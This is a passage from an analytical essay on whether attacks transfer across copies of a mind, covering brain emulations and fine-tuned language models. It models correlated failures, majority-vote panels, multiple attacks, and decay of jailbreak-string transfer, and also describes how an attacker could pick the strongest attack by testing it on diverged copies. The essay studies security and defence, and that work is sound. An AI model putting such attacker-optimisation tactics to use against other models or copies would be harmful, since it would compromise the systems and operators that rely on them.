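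Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They think emulation would be fairly safe if owners could protect their computing power, and more destabilising if that power were easy to steal. They tentatively favour open development, but warn that it may be more dangerous if computers can't be made secure. A similar trade-off applies to attack transfer, because publishing a mind would let both defenders and attackers search it for weaknesses. An attack that transfers could also do more harm if there were more copies, and Bostrom and Shulman expect digital minds to reproduce quickly and cheaply.

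Computer security has a better-developed literature on shared weaknesses. Schneier's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) compares widely used software to the genetically identical potatoes that succumbed to one disease in the Irish famine of the 1840s. If everyone runs the same program, one attack can affect everyone. Copied minds would also start out identical, but their experiences could make them less alike.

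### From a transfer rate to a number of copies

Let v(x) be the share of diverged copies that attack x defeats. If the attack reaches all N copies, it defeats N × v(x) of them. With v(x) at 22%, a false invoice sent to all one million bookkeepers would fool 220,000. The 22% is only an illustration. It matches the lowest retained share in Jin and colleagues' long training run, but a retained share is not a hit rate.

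A real population would mix copies that differ only in their memories with copies that have been retrained. Suppose 900,000 bookkeepers have the original weights and different memories, and the attack fools 70% of them. The other 100,000 have had further training, and the attack fools 22% of those. In total, it fools 630,000 + 22,000, or 652,000 copies. Halving the attack's success rate among the retrained copies would protect only 11,000 more, while retraining another 100,000 copies would protect 48,000 more.

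Operators would probably not train every copy separately, either. Suppose they train five versions and make 200,000 copies of each, and that an attack fools either every copy of a version or none. The million copies then have only five chances to resist. If the attack has an independent 22% chance of working on each version, it still fools 220,000 copies on average, but there is a 29% chance that it fools none and a 30% chance that it fools at least 400,000.

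### Why copies fail together

Engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable. One method is to have several teams write programs to the same specification, run them all and take a majority vote. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even programs written separately will tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

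They illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual probability is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6².

The same calculation works for copied minds:

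1. Choose an attack x at random from those an attacker might send.
2. Choose two copies at random. In a large population, each falls with probability v(x), so both fall with probability v(x)².
3. Average over the attacks. The probability that both copies fall is E[v(x)²], where E means the average.

This average equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

E[v(x)²] = (E[v(x)])² + Var[v(x)]

The variance measures how much v(x) differs between attacks, and it can't be negative. The probability that an attack defeats both of two copies is therefore at least the square of the average hit rate. The two are equal only if every attack defeats the same share of copies.

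In each of these invented cases, the average attack defeats 22% of copies.

| How strong the attacks are | Chance that two random copies both fall | Chance that the second falls if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack defeats 22% of copies | 4.8% | 22% |
| Half defeat 4% and half defeat 40% | 8.1% | 37% |
| 22% defeat every copy and the rest defeat none | 22% | 100% |

An operator can't use an average transfer rate to work out which row applies. To find out, they would have to try the same attacks on many copies and record how many copies each one defeats.

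*Modelling software design diversity* (2001), a review of this research, gives a small example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example, they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, because the failures cluster on a few difficult inputs.

The review also describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 programs written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Programs failed on the same test case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

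Those programs came from different authors, whereas copied minds share an original, but the formula still holds because it only requires choosing copies at random from the population. Shared ancestry does affect the values of v(x). When the copies and their circumstances are identical, an attack whose outcome doesn't depend on chance defeats all of them or none, as in the last row of the table. As the copies diverge, the attack can defeat some and not others, which gives v(x) a value between those extremes.

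Differences in circumstances alone can prevent many accidental failures. The review cites records from Tandem computer systems, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. These systems tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular states that the two machines did not share. Copies of a mind with the same weights but different memories resemble these machines. But the Tandem failures were accidental, whereas an attacker can look for a message that works in many states.

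### When the attacker can choose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, inputs arrive by chance, as they might for an aircraft's computer, but an attacker can choose them. To defeat as many copies as possible, the attacker's best choice is the attack with the largest v(x).

In the second row of the table, where half the attacks defeat 4% of copies and half defeat 40%, a random attack defeats 220,000 bookkeepers on average, while one of the stronger attacks defeats 400,000. A strong attack would not be hard to find, since ten attacks chosen at random would include at least one 99.9% of the time. If an attacker tried each of the ten on 20 diverged copies, a strong attack would defeat about eight copies on average and a weak one about one.

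This requires some diverged copies to practise on, but an attacker who has the original might be able to make them. Tan and colleagues similarly used other descendants of the same parent to design their attack. No experiment can establish the largest possible v(x), because researchers can test only the attacks they have found. The highest value they measure is therefore a lower limit on the true maximum.

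The figure that matters to the operator depends on how much harm a single copy can do. If any bookkeeper can empty the firm's main account, an attack that works on one copy in 10,000 is a disaster, because it works on about 100 of the million copies. Divergence helps more when the attacker needs many copies to fail at once.

An operator can arrange this by requiring several copies to vote on each large payment. In the table below, the attacker sends the same message to every voter, and the payment goes through if a majority approve it.

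| Number of copies voting | Attack that defeats 22% of copies | Attack that defeats 60% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 60% |
| 3 | 12% | 65% |
| 5 | 7% | 68% |
| 9 | 3% | 73% |

Voting reduces the attacker's chance of success if the attack defeats fewer than half the copies, but increases it if the attack defeats more than half. Eckhardt and Lee found the same reversal in software, where adding programs can make a system less reliable if most of them fail on certain inputs. In one of their invented examples, five programs would be enough to bring the chance of failure below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 are needed once shared difficulty is taken into account.

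A better panel would contain minds that are unlikely to fail on the same messages. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. They show that using different methods reduces simultaneous failures and, in theory, can make them rarer than if the programs failed independently, if the inputs that are hard for one kind of program are easy for another. For the bookkeepers, three voters with different training, or one from an unrelated original, could be safer than nine copies that differ only in the clients they have served.

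### Ten attacks instead of one

An attacker can also send several different messages. Suppose each of ten attacks defeats 22% of copies, and that whether a copy falls to one attack says nothing about whether it will fall to another. A copy resists each attack with probability 0.78, so:

share that fall to at least one attack = 1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

About 917,000 bookkeepers would fall to at least one of the ten attacks, although each attack alone would defeat only 220,000. Three attacks would defeat more than half the population.

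Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, because some copies will be easier to fool than others. The first few attacks tend to fool the easiest copies, so the remaining copies are more resistant than average, and each new attack fools fewer of them than it would if the attacks were independent.

Suppose half the bookkeepers have a 4% chance of falling to any one attack and half have a 40% chance. The average is still 22%. After ten attacks, about 34% of the more resistant half have fallen (1 − 0.96¹⁰), as have about 99% of the other half (1 − 0.6¹⁰). The total is 66%, or about 665,000 copies.

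| Attacks sent | Copies equally easy to fool | Half resistant, half easy to fool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 53% | 45% |
| 10 | 92% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 78% |

Such a split is plausible because success rates varied widely among descendants of one parent in Wu and colleagues' tests. In the most extreme split, every attack would work on the same 22% of copies and no others, so ten attacks would defeat no more copies than one.

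In the earlier calculation, two copies tend to fall to the same attack because attacks differ in strength. If we exchange copies and attacks, the same calculation shows that two attacks tend to defeat the same copy because copies differ in resistance. Littlewood and Miller prove that the software model has this symmetry exactly, between the choice of input and the choice of program.

The symmetry can also help an attacker. If attacks succeed on different copies, together they can defeat more copies than independent attacks would. Five attacks that each defeat 22% of copies could together defeat all of them if very few copies fell to more than one attack. Ten strings from one automated search will probably defeat many of the same copies. An optimised string, a persuasive letter and a backdoor trigger might overlap less, because they exploit different weaknesses.

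All these figures assume that the attacker can send ten messages to every copy without being noticed. If copies become suspicious after the first failed attempt, later attacks will succeed less often.

### What a life of experience amounts to

To apply the model measurements to copied minds, we need to know which kind of divergence results from experience. This depends on how the mind stores what it learns.

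A mind built like today's software agents could store its experiences as notes. Even a long career would then only add context, and every weakness in the weights would remain.

If operators regularly trained each copy on its own recent work, experience would resemble fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning removed about half the advantage of standard strings, and years of it might remove more.

An emulated brain would probably store its memories in the same connections it uses to think. In a living brain, learning changes the connections between neurons, so ordinary experience would change the emulation's equivalent of weights. A year of life would therefore do more than add context, but its effect could resemble either light fine-tuning or heavy retraining.

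Hanson expects ems' brains to become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, until they can no longer compete with younger ems after a few subjective centuries (centuries as the em experiences them). This suggests that experience leaves deep and lasting changes, but also that an older mind changes less with each new year. According to Reason, Hanson expects employers to copy ems at a subjective age of around 50. A copy's first separate year would then add about 2% to the experience it already shared with the others.

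How many years transfer takes to decay depends on how much experience counts as one training example. Suppose a copy works as a bookkeeper and handles 100 invoices a day, 250 days a year. If every invoice counts as one example, the copy reaches 800 examples in eight working days and 240,000 in about ten years. If only one invoice in 100 teaches it anything, those totals take about three years and 960 years. Jin and colleagues' strings lost more than a third of their advantage in the first 800 examples, so the same measurement could imply a large loss of transfer within two weeks or only after about three years.

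There is no better way to convert training examples into a copied mind's experience, because even for a language model, the number of examples alone does not determine how much it changes. Attack survival also depended on the learning rate, how new the examples were and which part of the model changed. A copy working as a bookkeeper may change less from its ten-thousandth routine invoice than from one unusual conversation.

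With real copied minds, an operator could skip the conversion and measure decay directly. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. An operator could take the saved versions from one em's career, try the same attack on each and plot its success against the time since copying. Repeating this for many ems would give a decay curve measured in years. A thief who stole the archive could run the same experiment. The experiment would raise ethical problems, since the subjects might be people.

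### Objections to the comparison

Developers usually add safety training late, after a model has learned nearly everything else it knows, and the effects of that training may depend on only a small set of weights. A person's honesty and caution develop over a lifetime, alongside their other abilities. Fine-tuning may therefore disturb a model's refusals far more easily than a new job would a careful bookkeeper's honesty. This is a strong reason not to apply the results on safety alignment drift to emulated people.

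This objection is less persuasive against the results on transfer as a whole. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened strings that force harmless wrong answers about as much as it weakened standard jailbreak strings, so thin safety training is probably not the main reason these attacks decay. If a mind's caution is more deeply rooted, the gaps in that caution may also be more deeply rooted. For example, copies of someone who has always trusted anyone who sounds official might keep that weakness through many changes of job.

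It's also uncertain whether brains are vulnerable to anything like an optimised string. The automated search for these strings works because the attacker can calculate how small changes to the input affect a model's response. Someone with a stolen emulation could run it repeatedly and compare its responses, but nobody knows whether this would uncover strange inputs that control it or only better versions of ordinary lies. If only ordinary lies work, the evidence on optimised strings is less relevant, and the baseline for unrelated minds may be high, because many lies fool people who have little in common.

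Another objection is that emulated brains may change more deeply than fine-tuned models do. Hanson's reply to Shulman suggests that emulations adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge. Wang could blend ordinary chat models with their parents, but not heavily retrained ones. If Hanson is right, experienced emulations may be more like the heavily retrained models. Jin and colleagues' original strings seldom worked on CodeLlama, another heavily retrained model.

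But deep change does not guarantee protection, since strings from Wang, Xu and colleagues' joint search worked much more often on a version of CodeLlama. Two minds that are hard to merge can also still respond to a lie in the same way. Hanson expects an em to trust copies of the same original more than people trust their families or identical twins, which would make little sense if the copies soon became strangers. His forecast is about ems' social lives, though, so we can infer little from it about how long any particular weakness would last.

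This objection mostly does not apply to short-lived copies. Even if brains change more deeply than models over ten years, a spur that lasts an hour will hardly change. A population could therefore contain a few well-diverged veterans and a huge number of nearly identical temporary workers. Averaging over the veterans alone would make the whole population look much safer than it was.

Minds can learn from attacks, which is probably the most important difference from the experiments. Most of the tests used models whose weights stayed fixed during the attack. A person who loses money to a false invoice may become suspicious of all invoices, and can warn others before they receive one. If an attacker has to approach the copies one at a time, the attack might soon stop working.

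The benefit could be very large. Suppose each bookkeeper that falls for the invoice has a 1% chance of realising it immediately and warning all the others, who then stop falling for it. An attacker who sends the invoices one by one would fool about 100 copies, on average, before a warning stopped the attack. If the attacker sends them all simultaneously, no warning arrives in time, and a 22% hit rate means 220,000 copies are fooled. In this example, the speed of the warning matters far more than how much the copies have diverged.

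Copies might fail to learn from an attack for the same reason they fell for it. If the original couldn't tell that a certain kind of invoice was false, its copies may not realise afterwards that they were fooled, and the chance of an alarm could be much lower than 1%. In Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory, the memories that protected agents were of refusing an attack, not of falling for one.

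The way operators manage copies also affects whether the copies learn from attacks. Under Shulman's scheme, a fresh copy of the saved mind replaces each worker after a short time. This would remove any false beliefs an attacker had planted in the worker, but also anything the worker had learned about the attack. Unless the operator added the lesson to the saved mind or gave it to each new copy, the attacker could try the same invoice again the next day.
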